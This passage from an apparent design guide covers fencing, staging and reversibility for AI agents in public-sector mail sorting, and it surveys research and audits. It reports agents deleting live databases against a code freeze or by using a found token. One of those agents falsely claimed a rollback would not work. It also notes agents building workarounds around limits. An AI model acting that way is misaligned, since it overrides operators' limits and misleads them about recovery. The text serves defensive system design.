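The rows come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Ma and Schmid's figures come from one older model, GPT-4o mini. Some of the lost work was work that the agents should not have done. Millstone and colleagues counted blocked requests as unfinished, and 12 of their 71 tasks included a request that the rules prohibited or put on hold. The share of runs that completed the permitted work safely rose from 22.0% to 58.9%.

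CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. For the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, it reduced completed tasks by 13.4 points instead of 21.6. Most of the failures occurred because the first model had to write its plan before seeing the data. This should be less of a problem for sorting mail than for open-ended research, because the steps in sorting mail rarely change. Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote this study, also helped to develop CaMeL, so an independent test would be useful.

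Limits can also make an agent slower and more expensive. Davidovich and colleagues cite a 2.8-fold increase in tokens, the units of text a model processes, for CaMeL. In their own tests, the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. A simple check by ordinary software adds little delay. SecureClaw's basic rule check took about 15 milliseconds, whereas a model may take a second or more to respond.

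### Harmless tools that are risky together

A tool that reads social services files could help the mail sorter find the right unit, and a tool that replies to residents could save clerks time. With both, the sorter could send confidential information out of the office. Millstone and colleagues use the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Such an agent can cause harm even while doing its assigned task. The dispatch tool removes the external communication because it can't write to anyone outside the office.

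Designers should therefore review combinations of tools as well as individual ones. Four tools form only 6 pairs, but 20 form 190, which is another reason to provide few tools. Delegation makes the review harder because two tools that are risky together may belong to different agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing, at the design stage, how permissions combine across an organisation's agents, to find combinations that need approval or redesign.

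Software can also check an entire plan before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL's rules apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily express a requirement about the whole run. Their extension examines every path through the plan. It can reject a plan that would disconnect a computer from the network without approval, then prompt the model to fix the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it may also reject some safe plans.

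None of these methods fully solves the problem. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and listed limits on combined actions among the main unresolved gaps. In Millstone and colleagues' test, four answers contained a protected value that the model had not been given but had worked out from permitted information.

### Fences that are too tight

A letter meant for a court or a neighbouring town, for example, may belong to none of the 40 units. If the dispatch tool accepts only those 40 codes, the model may choose the closest one, and the unusual case will look like an ordinary error. A 41st option, "none of these", could send the letter to a clerk.

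Agents don't necessarily stop when they hit a limit. Davidovich and colleagues found that strict settings made 7 of the 89 tasks impossible. On the other 82, 2.4% of runs ended early under normal settings and 2.7% under strict ones, but more runs ran out of time or produced wrong solutions under strict settings. In two tasks the researchers studied closely, nearly all the extra cost came from agents building workarounds.

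When SecureClaw blocks an action, its error message suggests a safe alternative, such as saving a draft and requesting approval. In a test on 50 tasks, these suggestions raised the completion rate from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded. The messages came from fixed templates, so they didn't reveal protected information.

An office can find many restrictions that are too tight before the agent starts work. Davidovich and colleagues ran each task's known solution under the strict settings. The agents' success rate hardly changed on tasks where that solution still worked (73.8% to 71.8%), but fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on tasks that were still possible but needed a different solution. The office could run a similar check on a year of correctly sorted letters to see whether the dispatch tool would have accepted each destination. If 150 of 10,000 letters went to destinations not on the tool's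 list, staff could decide whether to add those destinations or handle the letters themselves.

### Permissions borrowed from a person

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's login. The agent can then open everything the employee can, but without the habits and judgement that normally limit what a person looks at. A clerk with access to 200,000 files opens only the one a letter concerns, whereas an agent with the same login could search all of them, and the register would accept every request. The log might also show the clerk's name for actions the agent took.

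A separate account for the agent makes its actions easier to trace, but that account also needs limits. In Millstone and colleagues' design, every action has to stay within three limits: what the account can reach, what the data's owner allows, and what the agent's rules allow. The team that builds the agent can tighten the owner's limit but can't loosen it. For the mail sorter, the owner of the register might allow agents to read only the 30,000 parking files, and the agent's rules might narrow this to the file whose number appears in the letter.

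When an agent works for a particular employee, that employee's access rights should also limit what the agent can do. Otherwise, a trainee who can't open health files could ask the agent to open them. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, except that the person misusing the agent's access is a colleague rather than a stranger.

An office can filter what the agent sees only if it knows what each system returns. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers, of which only 234 had a formal description of their output. An office with older software may have to write these descriptions itself, and any field it overlooks may reach the agent unfiltered.

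### Rules that grow stale

The list of 40 units is correct only until the next reorganisation. If the office moves parking objections to a new unit and nobody updates the list, the dispatch tool will reject the right destination and accept the old one. Zhou and Zhang describe a related problem with delayed actions. An approved message may wait in a queue, and the contact may change or someone may withdraw the approval before it goes out.

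Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes giving an agent's permissions a version number that changes whenever the permissions do. In one example, a trading agent receives approval for an order under version 41. Market conditions then change and no longer justify the agent's earlier authority, so its trading limit falls and the version becomes 42, even though nobody has edited a policy or altered the agent. The program that would submit the order rejects it because the approval has the old version number, and the order needs fresh approval.

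The mail office could use the same method. If the list of units changes while a letter is waiting to go out, the dispatch tool would reject the old request and have the sorter choose again. Shajari tested the approach only in simulated trading, and it responds only to changes that reach the system. Each list therefore needs a named owner who hears about reorganisations before they take effect. That person should also review rejected requests, because a sudden run of them for one unit may be the first sign that the list is out of date.

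## Write staging and what can be undone

Tool fencing can't stop an error that looks like a valid request. Suppose the office lets the mail sorter update addresses in the case register, and the sorter misreads the new address in the parking letter. The misread address is in a valid format, so the tool accepts it. With write staging, the tool would save the address as a draft, and a clerk could discard it before anyone relied on it.

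### What it means to undo an action

*POLAR* (2026) explains that in planning theory, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions can restore the earlier state. An office needs a stricter test, because that sequence might include a lawsuit. The office has to ask how much the correction would cost, how long it would take and who would have to cooperate. The answers depend on the action and its effects, not on whether a manager approved it.

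| Type of correction | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding a draft | A clerk deletes the pending address | Nothing outside the draft layer |
| True undo | A clerk restores the old address before anyone has used the new one | An entry in the log |
| Compensating action | The office refunds a fee that it charged twice | Both transactions, and any overdraft charge that the first one caused |

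A compensating action offsets an earlier action without erasing it. The same error may need a different correction as time passes. Restoring the resident's old address within an hour probably undoes the error completely. If a hearing notice has already gone to the wrong address and the resident has missed the hearing, restoring the old address won't reverse that.

Payments, messages and deletions often can't literally be undone because they take effect in systems that the agent doesn't control, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back an agent's actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance whether the office can compensate for each action fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation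 for those it can't compensate for at all.

### Staging a change step by step

Suppose the resident's record is at version 12 and still holds the old address. Staging the change takes five steps:

1. The agent reads the record and calls a tool that proposes the new address.
2. The office's software saves the proposal as pending, together with the version number, a link to the letter and an identifier for this change. The register still shows the old address.
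3. A clerk compares the proposal with the letter and promotes or rejects it. In some designs, a rule makes this choice.
4. A separate commit program checks that the record is still at version 12, that the clerk approved exactly this address, and that no change with this identifier has already gone through.
5. If every check passes, the program writes the new address and the record moves to version 13. If the clerk rejected the draft, the program discards it. If a check failed, the program asks for a new proposal.

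The version check stops the agent's draft from overwriting newer information. For example, the resident might phone on Tuesday to correct the house number, and a clerk might enter the correction directly, which moves the record to version 13. If a colleague promotes the agent's draft on Wednesday, the commit program rejects it because it was based on an earlier version.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval to the version of the record, the exact content, the evidence that the reviewer saw, the path the workflow took and the version of the approval rules. The commit program can use each approval only once. In a test on 999 artificial workflows, the researchers' checking program accepted every correct workflow and rejected every one with a missing or misplaced approval. The researchers created the faults themselves and have not compared the design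 with an approval system in live use.

### Who can commit, and how often

Staging fails if the agent can also write to the register directly. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the person who approved a software change used to hold the login that carried it out, so approval and action went together. An agent may now hold that login while a person reviews the change on another screen, and the agent could act without waiting for approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore give the login only to the commit program. Many coding agents don't meet this condition because they can access the user's credentials when they run commands.

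*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* applies the same principle to a computer's files. Its system, YoloFS, holds every change in a separate layer until the user commits it. The agent can inspect the changes and return to an earlier draft, but it can't commit. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, such as a script that secretly altered other files, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other 3, the damage looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject it. Agents completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, as many as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less often.

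YoloFS also lets reviewers judge a command by its results rather than its text, because the command has already run on the draft copy. The user sees which files it changed, deleted or renamed. An office could likewise show a clerk the old and new versions of a record side by side. Staging doesn't control what an agent reads, so YoloFS requires permission before an agent opens sensitive files.

The identifier guards against duplicate payments when a request is retried. Suppose the commit program sends a refund and the connection drops before the bank replies. The refund may or may not have gone through, so retrying could pay the resident twice and giving up could leave them unpaid. If both attempts carry the same identifier, the bank's system can recognise the second as a repeat and return the result of the first.

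The office's software should create this identifier once for each approved change. If the model generated a new one for each attempt, the bank would treat the attempts as separate refunds. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the identifier from the approval record, which ties it to a single decision. The method works only if the receiving system stores the identifiers it receives. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes systems that keep a lasting record of each completed request. Without such a record, an agent that restarts after a crash may repeat an irreversible action.

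### When the old system has no drafts

Many case registers have no pending state, so any change takes effect as soon as someone saves it. Safin and Balta suggest building a staging layer outside the register, with a commit step that a person starts, though they note that this adds delay. The agent would write proposals to its own small database, and the commit program would copy the approved ones into the register. Asking clerks to retype the approved proposals would be easier to set up but would introduce typing errors.

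If an old register also lacks version numbers, the software can save the values that the agent read and compare them with the current values just before writing. Someone could still change the record between the comparison and the write, though the gap may last only a fraction of a second, so the office should hold a lock through both steps if the register offers one.

### Two-phase commit and sagas

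Staging one record is fairly simple, but a job may change records in several systems. Approving a parking permit might involve charging a fee, updating the register and ordering a badge from a printing company. If the order fails, the resident has paid for a permit that never arrives.

Database engineers developed two-phase commit for this problem. In the first phase, a coordinating program has every system prepare its change and confirm that it can finish. In the second, the program has them all commit if every system confirmed, and otherwise has them all cancel. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) recounts the main objection, that such transactions suit business processes poorly because they run for a long time. The fee system can't keep an account locked all weekend while a permit waits for an official. The printing company's system may not support the method at all.

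A saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987, divides the job into smaller transactions that commit immediately. Each has a compensating action to undo it. If the badge order fails, the software works backwards, cancelling the register entry and then refunding the fee. No system has to wait for the others, but the resident can see the charge and the permit before the software reverses them.

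Researchers have adapted sagas to AI agents. *POLAR* describes SagaLLM, a 2025 system that generates compensating actions when it builds a workflow, and STRATUS, in which a separate agent undoes completed actions by working back through a list of them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises SagaLLM for relying on a model to find the right compensation for each tool, since the model may invent one that doesn't work. An office has few enough tools that programmers can write and test compensating actions in advance.

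Compensation is also harder when several agents work at once. If a second agent has already sent a letter because the permit was in the register, cancelling the permit does not recall the letter.

### Atomix and the emails that should not have gone out

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, use the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, a saga can cancel the hotel, perhaps for a fee, but it can't unsend the email. Their system, Atomix, therefore treats each action according to what someone can do about it afterwards:

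- **Reversible actions**, such as the hotel reservation, run immediately. If the job fails, the software compensates for them in reverse order.
- **Bufferable actions**, such as edits to a local file, wait in a draft and take effect when the job commits.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as the email, wait at a gate. The agent receives a message that the email is in the queue, and the software sends it only when the job commits.

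Before committing, the software closes the agent's job to further changes and confirms that no earlier work on the same records is still under way. If another job has since changed something the agent read, the software cancels the agent's job so that the agent can start again from current information.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate on 500 jobs that should have ended without an email, for reasons such as a failed tool or outdated information. They compared Atomix with their own versions of other methods.

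| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No recovery method | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly labelled | 300 |
| Restoring an earlier checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Try-confirm-cancel (each tool has separate steps to reserve and confirm) | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also sent all 500 emails that should have gone out. The two older methods that matched Atomix needed about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Holding the email back is what prevents the leak, so an office with only a few tools could get the same protection from a simpler system.

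Atomix also helped agents recover from faults. In simulated customer service, the researchers gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. With Atomix, agents finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving errors behind, compared with between 0% and 7% for six alternatives. Restoring a checkpoint worked about as well as Atomix, with 16 of 30 tasks finished. The researchers chose the fault rate as a stress test, so these figures don't predict how often an office's jobs would succeed.

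The design relies on people describing each tool correctly. When the descriptions listed too few of the records a job depended on, the researchers counted 66 rule violations in 200 trials. For an address change, the version check should therefore cover everything the proposal relied on. If the resident has just appointed a lawyer to receive all mail, checking only the address field would miss the appointment.

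Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen. If a job sends a letter and then a payment, and the payment fails, the letter has already gone. The software can only stop, record what went out and alert someone. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no layer above the tools can solve this, because the receiving systems would have to support a shared commit.

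### Payments, deletions, notices and shared drafts

A **payment** is easy to stop while it is pending, and the office can hold payments for a daily run so staff have time to check them. After the money leaves, the office depends on the recipient to return it. A refund to a bank account may take a day, but recovering benefit money that a family has spent may take years. So the same tool can need different treatment depending on who receives the money.

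Software can stage a deletion by hiding the record first and erasing it later, which engineers call a soft delete. In the 290 reports about agents and files, among cases where the outcome was known, harm was permanent in 40% and easy to repair in 31%. Users noticed immediately in 83% of the cases where this was recorded, so even a short grace period before erasure would often help. The share is probably lower in an office, since people rarely report losses they haven't noticed. A closed case file may go unopened for a year, and a 48-hour grace period would then protect very little. The office should set the period by how often staff use the record, within the limits data protection law puts on keeping it.

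An official notice can start an appeal period when it reaches the resident. Safin and Balta give a completed filing as an example of an action that only formal cancellation or appeal can reverse. A second letter can correct a mistaken refusal, but the resident may already have paid a lawyer, so staging must cover the letter as well as the register entry.

An outbox is one way to keep a decision and its notice together. The software saves outgoing messages to the outbox in the same transaction as the decision, and a separate program then sends them. *Mnemosyne* (2026) uses this method so that nothing leaves the system without a record. If a refusal doesn't commit, no letter goes to the resident. If the mail system is down, the letter stays in the outbox, where staff can see that the resident hasn't heard yet.

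A **draft that others already rely on** is hard to discard. If the parking unit can see the pending address and sends a permit there, rejecting the draft won't bring the permit back. *MemTX* (2026), a system for agents' shared memory, hides staged entries from other agents until they commit. It also does not commit an entry that depends on one awaiting withdrawal. But when drafts are hidden, two clerks may unknowingly work on the same change. To prevent this, an office could show staff that a change is pending without letting other software use the new value.

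### Is an email reversible?

Safin and Balta class emailing a letter to staff as reversible, so they didn't stage it in their document-sorting example. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Neither email can be unsent, but the cases differ in who receives the email and what a correction restores, which explains the apparent disagreement.

| Email | What a correction restores | Treat it as |
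|---|---|---|
| An ordinary letter goes to the wrong unit | The right unit gets the letter, a little late | Reversible |
| A letter with health details goes to a unit that may not see them | The right unit gets the letter, but staff have read the details | Irreversible |
| A resident receives the wrong opening hours | The right hours, unless the resident has already made the trip | Partly reversible |
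| A resident receives a wrong refusal | A new decision, but not the time or money the resident has spent | Irreversible |

Both classifications are therefore reasonable for the emails they were meant to cover. The first row also depends on a colleague noticing the mistake and forwarding the letter. If nobody reads the letter until after a deadline, the error becomes much harder to repair.

A wrong label can let unwanted emails go out, as it did in the Atomix test, so an office should label each combination of recipient and content, not the email tool as a whole. The dispatch tool could then send ordinary letters to its 40 internal units immediately and hold messages to residents in the outbox for approval.

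### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with details of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin had declared a "code freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes. After the deletion, the agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually.

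The freeze failed because the agent could still delete data. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which is a form of tool fencing. Write staging would also have helped, since Lemkin could have rejected a pending deletion. The agent's false statement about the rollback is a reason to test recovery in advance rather than ask the agent whether it will work.

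In a second case, in spring 2026, a coding agent went around staging and deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that one call deleted both the database and the backups stored with it, and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

Railway, the hosting company, already let users review changes on its dashboard before they took effect, and undo a deletion there within 48 hours. But the agent didn't use the dashboard. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's computer and sent a request straight to Railway's API, which deleted the data immediately. The token gave access to the customer's whole account, although Railway also offered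 tokens limited to a single project.

Railway recovered the data, which partly contradicted early reports that the backups were gone. The deletion had only made them appear unavailable. Railway (2026) then extended the 48-hour grace period to its programming interface. A token with narrower permissions might have prevented the deletion, and the grace period would have made it easy to reverse. An office that stages changes in its web interface should check that the older interfaces behind it also stage them. It should also keep a backup that the agent's credentials can't reach.

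*AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition in October 2026.

### Drafts that nobody reads

How much write staging saves depends on d, the share of errors that someone or something stops at the draft stage:

Average loss per error = d × cost of discarding a draft + (1 − d) × cost of a committed error

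Suppose a discarded draft costs 5 euros in wasted work and a committed error costs 200 euros. If software promotes every draft automatically, no errors are stopped (d = 0) and the average loss per error is 200 euros. If reviewers stop 13.6% of errors, as in Anthropic's experiment, the average loss falls to about 173 euros. To reach the 40 euros assumed in the earlier comparison of designs, the office would have to stop about 82% of errors while they are still drafts.

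Automatic promotion of writes can be easy to overlook. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a check on an agent's writes before they run. If the check flags a proposal, the software discards it and the agent tries again. After two flagged attempts, the third goes through unchecked to keep the agent from getting stuck, even though the case has already failed twice. An office should send the third attempt to a clerk instead.

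Committing drafts after 24 hours unless someone objects is as risky as letting an unanswered escalation go ahead. Leaving drafts pending indefinitely can also cause harm, because a resident may be waiting for the result. If staff can't keep up with the drafts, the office may need to stage fewer kinds of change.

Some rules for automatic promotion work much better than others. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed records of past human decisions to see what would have happened if rules had replaced some reviews. One rule let through short, low-risk passages of machine-translated Wikipedia articles that had passed automated checks. The original reviewers had decided differently in about 63% of the additional cases it let through. Many of their edits may have been stylistic, but the rule clearly skipped work that people thought necessary. For software changes, a rule that covered only documentation,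 combined with reusing earlier approvals, disagreed with reviewers in about 1% of the skipped cases.

An office could run the same comparison before it automates any promotion. For address changes, it could take a year of drafts that clerks reviewed and count how many the clerks corrected but the proposed rule would have committed. The count is only as reliable as the reviews, so the office should leave out drafts that clerks approved in bulk or without opening the letter.

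## A worked case in public-sector document processing

Safin and Balta's document sorter has no write staging and no checkpoint before it sends email. It relies on the other four tactics and on staff noticing when they receive an email by mistake. The design makes sense for its job, but its safety depends on facts that Safin and Balta don't report. Small additions to the job would also call for different tactics.

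### How the document sorter works

The organisation receives a continuous stream of PDFs, emails with attachments and receipts. Each item needs a responsible unit, a summary and an email that passes it on. Expert staff already managed the sorting through a document management system, which has a web page for people and an interface for other software. According to Safin and Balta, high autonomy was attractive because the work is repetitive, success is well defined, and a person receives every email. The design has five parts:

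1. The agent reads case records and document details through the existing interface. A fence blocks every write that classification and dispatch don't need.
2. The interface couldn't turn documents into text or send email, so the designers added a tool for each. The email tool raised the agent's agency from level 3 (read-only) to level 4 (reversible writes).
3. One sub-agent summarises each item. The experts used to read the title and skim the text before they chose a unit, and the designers copied this habit.
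4. A second sub-agent takes the summary and the output of the organisation's existing machine-learning classifiers, which are programs trained to sort items into categories, and writes a justification for the proposed unit.
5. At first, an expert had to review the unit, the summary and the justification before an email could go out. As the classifiers improved, the designers dropped this checkpoint from the production version. An item now goes to an expert only if the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold.

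The sorter therefore has level 4 agency for all items. Its autonomy is level 5 for items above the threshold and level 4 for the rest. The designers aimed for the "transformative agent", which has high agency and high autonomy, but stopped one level short on agency because the sorter never writes to an authoritative record.

The system usefully bases escalation on a classifier's score, which an office can check against thousands of past items, rather than on a language model's assessment of its own work. But the score covers only the choice of unit, so an item with a faulty summary can still be sent out without being escalated.

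### Was it safe to drop the checkpoint?

Safin and Balta's reason for dropping the checkpoint is that the expected frequency of misdirected items was too low to make checking every item worthwhile. Testing this requires the classifiers' accuracy, the confidence threshold, the monthly volume and the cost of a misdirected item. The paper gives none of these, so a reader can't run the threshold calculation for escalation or tell whether the classifiers were right 90% or 99.9% of the time when the checkpoint was removed.

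Error frequency is also a poor guide by itself. Suppose the sorter handles 10,000 items a month and misdirects 100 of them. Ninety-five are ordinary letters that cost 60 euros each to put right, and five contain health details and cost 5,000 euros each. The ordinary letters cost 5,700 euros in total, and the five with health details cost 25,000. Halving the ordinary mistakes would remove almost half of all errors but save less than a tenth of the loss.

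Published figures from similar systems suggest that high accuracy isn't guaranteed. The closest parallel is a tool at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. *Correspondence Triage*, the tool's official transparency record, describes how it classifies and summarises about 30,540 emails a month and logs many of them in a case management system. One model decides whether an email should go to another department, receive a standard reply or continue to a case record. Its accuracy in tests is about 60%. If the test emails were typical, the model initially puts about 12,000 emails a month in the wrong category. The tool is still useful because staff review every email afterwards and can overwrite the model's choice.

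The 60% was an improvement on the old model, which FCDO found scored only about 34%. Yet the same record lists 73% for an email classifier that appears to be that old model, and FCDO doesn't explain the gap. One likely cause is that the training examples were emails cut down to the passage that showed the category, which are much easier to sort than whole emails. An office that had dropped its checkpoint because of the 73% would have badly underestimated its error rate.

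Germany's federal digital ministry, BMDS, ran 20 pilots of AI products in local government between March and May 2026. In the district of Borken, software split, named and classified the documents in applications for help with care costs. BMDS's *Deutschland kann KI* puts the software's accuracy at 76.7%, against a target of more than 90%. Processing time still fell by 20% with people making every final decision, so this kind of software can save work without acting alone. Another pilot, in the Neckar-Odenwald district, tested a platform for incoming mail. Answering requests for personal data had taken two to four weeks, and with the platform it took a day at most, but BMDS gives no error rate for the platform.

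The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) publishes even less about accuracy. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes two DWP tools that read about 25,000 scanned letters a day. One looks for signs that the writer is vulnerable, such as a mention of suicide, and the other gives the remaining letters one of nine labels, such as "change of address". Developers tested them on at least 15 invented documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed, and the model passed every test. Fifteen documents for each of nine themes is 135, and even a perfect score on 135 randomly sampled real letters would be compatible with an error rate of about 2%, or roughly 500 letters a day. Daily staff reviews of the output after launch are better evidence, but DWP publishes no figures from them.

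None of this shows that Safin and Balta's classifiers are weak, since they may have fewer categories to choose from or far more training data. But the other organisations all kept people involved after sorting, so an organisation that dispatches without review should be able to show why its case is different.

### When the recipient is the safety net

Safin and Balta left out write staging because they class an internal email as reversible and because the recipients provide "a natural error-correction layer". This is reasonable for an ordinary letter. A parks department clerk who gets a parking objection has no use for it and will probably forward it. This safeguard is much less reliable in three situations.

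If a health record is emailed to the wrong unit, forwarding it to the right one doesn't undo the disclosure. The summary in the email may even reveal the diagnosis before anyone opens the attachment. The organisation could avoid most of this harm by emailing only a link to the record and its summary. The document management system would then check the recipient's access rights, and a clerk without them would see only that something had arrived.

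A missed deadline is different because staff may not notice it in time. If the parking letter sits for three weeks in the inbox of someone on leave, the office may miss its own reply deadline, or the resident may lose a right. Ordinary software should therefore record the arrival date before any sorting starts, so that misrouting can't change it. The office could also run a separate check for urgent matters on every item, whatever the classifier's score.

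Staff could use such a check to decide what to read first, but not what to leave unread. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reports on a tool that screens two million messages a month from people who claim Universal Credit, a UK benefit. The tool finds 79.7% of the messages it should flag, and 15.3% of its flags are correct. For every 1,000 messages that need attention, it would miss about 200 and raise about 4,400 false alarms. A case manager reads every message anyway, so if the tool misses one, staff can still help, but later.

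The third weakness is that recipients may assume the sorting was right, particularly when a well-written justification comes with the item. An audit of mail at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which received more than nine million packets in 2025, shows the possible consequences. Automation handled most of the packets. Fewer than 1% went to the department's benefits staff, because neither the software nor contractors could match them to a person. If staff can't identify the sender either, they certify the packet as unidentifiable, and the claim inside isn't processed further.

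The VA inspector general's *Review of VBA's Unidentifiable Mail Certification Process* (2026) examined 269 mail packets that staff had certified as unidentifiable. From this sample, the auditors estimated that staff had wrongly certified about 35,100 of 164,000 packets, or 21%, between July 2018 and March 2025. Each certification required three people. One supervisor admitted to certifying steps without carrying them out, and the third reviewer only had to confirm that the first two had recorded their steps.

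In one case, a veteran applied for disability compensation in February 2019 and named the hospital that was treating him. The hospital's records would have identified him, but all three reviewers signed off on the packet as unidentifiable. The department processed his claim in March 2026, after the auditors pointed it out, and he turned out not to be owed more money. Another veteran, whose application contained a social security number and a date of birth, had to apply again eight months later and appears to have lost about $34,782 because the benefit started from the date of the second application.

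Finding the sender of an unmarked letter is harder than noticing that a letter belongs to another unit, so the 21% doesn't apply to Safin and Balta's recipients. The auditors also looked only at mail that the automation had failed to match, so their findings don't show how often it confidently matched a packet to the wrong person. The findings are more relevant to the experts who receive the sorter's low-confidence items. The department reported that 40% of the claims assistants who might handle such mail had no phone to call a claimant, and many couldn't open the hospital records they were supposed to search. None of the 208 quality reviews of mail processing in the 2025 financial year covered unidentifiable mail. When escalation replaces a checkpoint, the experts see only the hard cases, so the designer has to check that they can settle them.

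Recipients could catch the sorter's mistakes more reliably with a "not ours" button that returns the item to an expert and records the error. An alert would flag items that nobody opens. The office could then count the known errors, though it would still miss misrouted items that recipients accept.

### Three additions to the sorter's job

A manager who likes the sorter might naturally ask for any of the following tasks next, but each one removes something that made the original design acceptable.

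| New task | Main tactics to add | Agency | Autonomy at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to the case file | Write staging, with a fence on the fields | 4 while the entry is pending | 4 |
| Reply to the citizen | Checkpoint before sending, with an outbox | 5 | 4 |
| Propose a decision on a benefit | Checkpoint before the decision, with a fence on the outcome field | 4, because the agent only drafts | 4 at most |

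Suppose first that the sorter files each letter in the case register instead of emailing it. If it puts the parking letter in a neighbour's file, no one receives a stray email they could send back. The letter is missing from the right file, and the neighbour's file now contains someone else's medical details. Safin and Balta write that this change would have called for write staging. The clerk in the receiving unit can promote the draft with the least extra work, since they have to open the letter anyway and can confirm the case number in a few seconds. A fence should limit the agent to adding a document and its date, with no access to fields such as case status.

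FCDO's tool already writes to a case management system, and FCDO says its key risk is wrong data in those records, such as an incorrect name or email address. Staff review the information before any response goes to the public. This protects the person who wrote in, but a colleague may rely on the wrong record before someone corrects it. Keeping each entry pending until staff review it would avoid that.

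When the agent replies to citizens, no expert receives its output. A resident who reads "you have until 30 June to object" has no way to tell that the right date was 13 June. Every substantive reply therefore needs a checkpoint, whatever the agent's confidence, and should wait in an outbox until a clerk approves it. A fence should restrict replies to the address in the case file, so that a letter can't direct the reply elsewhere. The office could exempt from the checkpoint a fixed acknowledgement that contains only the date of arrival and a reference number.

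UK departments have kept to this division of work. The FCDO's tool can suggest a standard reply to a repeated enquiry, but employees prepare, sign off and release all responses. The Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter* describes a tool that searches briefing documents and writes a first draft. The department calculates that this is 30 times quicker than its existing process. Unless that figure already includes checking, the gain will be smaller. If a reply used to take an hour and the tool takes two minutes, a ten-minute check reduces the gain from 30 times to five.

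The outbox also needs an alert for unsent letters. VA OIG's *VBA Did Not Ensure Employees Sent Some Letters* concerns an application that assembles letters for veterans but doesn't send them until an employee clicks "send". Some employees never did, so those letters didn't go out. A resident who receives nothing can't tell whether a letter is waiting to be released or was never written.

The third addition, having the agent propose whether the office should grant or refuse a benefit, is the most serious. The AI Act's exemption for procedural tasks would no longer cover the agent, and many legal systems require an official to make the decision. Escalation alone is not enough, because proposals the agent is confident about would skip the official. Every decision needs a checkpoint, and the outcome field should accept entries only from the official's account. The official also needs the original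 documents, not just a summary written to help a sorter choose a unit.

A system that sorts documents well may not do this kind of work well. In Borken, accuracy fell from 76.7% for sorting documents to 60% for the next step, checking applicants' assets.

Two US audits show what the official should look for. In both, the software decides by fixed rules rather than with a language model, but it also reads scanned documents and can complete a case without a person. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 payments that the software granted to surviving relatives over a year. The software could only grant claims, and staff handled the rest. The evidence supported most of the grants, but at least 2% led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million.

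The auditors estimated that at least 8,000 of the 8,100 cases had a legal or procedural defect, although an official who checked only whether the claimant was entitled would have approved nearly all of them. Most decisions cited only the death certificate and left out other evidence. At least 7,000 notices omitted the findings in the claimant's favour, which bind the department in later decisions. An analyst had reported the missing evidence in April 2020, but the responsible service closed the report that month without fixing the problem. The checklist for automated cases covered whether the software had read the data and decided correctly, but not the legal content of the notice.

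In a separate audit of automated burial benefits, VA OIG estimated that 83% of claims contained an error and 16% led to underpayment. The software processed most burial allowances correctly but mishandled 79% of claims for transport costs. A single accuracy figure for the whole service would have hidden this difference, so a benefits office should record errors separately for each type of payment.

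### Funding rules that nobody signs off

Safin and Balta's second example is the service that matches community projects to public funding. Applicants can correct the description of their project before a search, but nobody approves the rules an agent has written to decide which of the thousands of programmes they see.

The designers used mostly familiar tactics. They added a tool that turns postcodes and place names into standard codes. The rules run in a sandbox, so a faulty one can't reach other systems. If the system can't tell whether an applicant is eligible for a programme, it shows them the programme with a note saying so.

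Using unapproved rules is riskier than dispatching letters without review, although both have level 4 agency and level 5 autonomy. A misdirected letter affects one resident, while a wrong rule affects everyone who searches until someone corrects it. Suppose a programme accepts associations that are "registered or in the process of registering", and the agent writes a rule that requires a registration number. Every association still registering then gets a clear "no". The sandbox doesn't catch the error because the rule does nothing technically dangerous, and escalation doesn't catch it because the verdict is clear. Applicants can't correct the mistake because they never see the programme.

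Safin and Balta seem to be aware of the difficulty. They place rule-writing at level 4, where changes are easy to undo, but elsewhere describe the challenge as "managing the risk of irreversible rule generation". Both descriptions are partly true. Someone can edit the rule in a minute, but a group that missed the application deadline because of it has lost its chance to apply.

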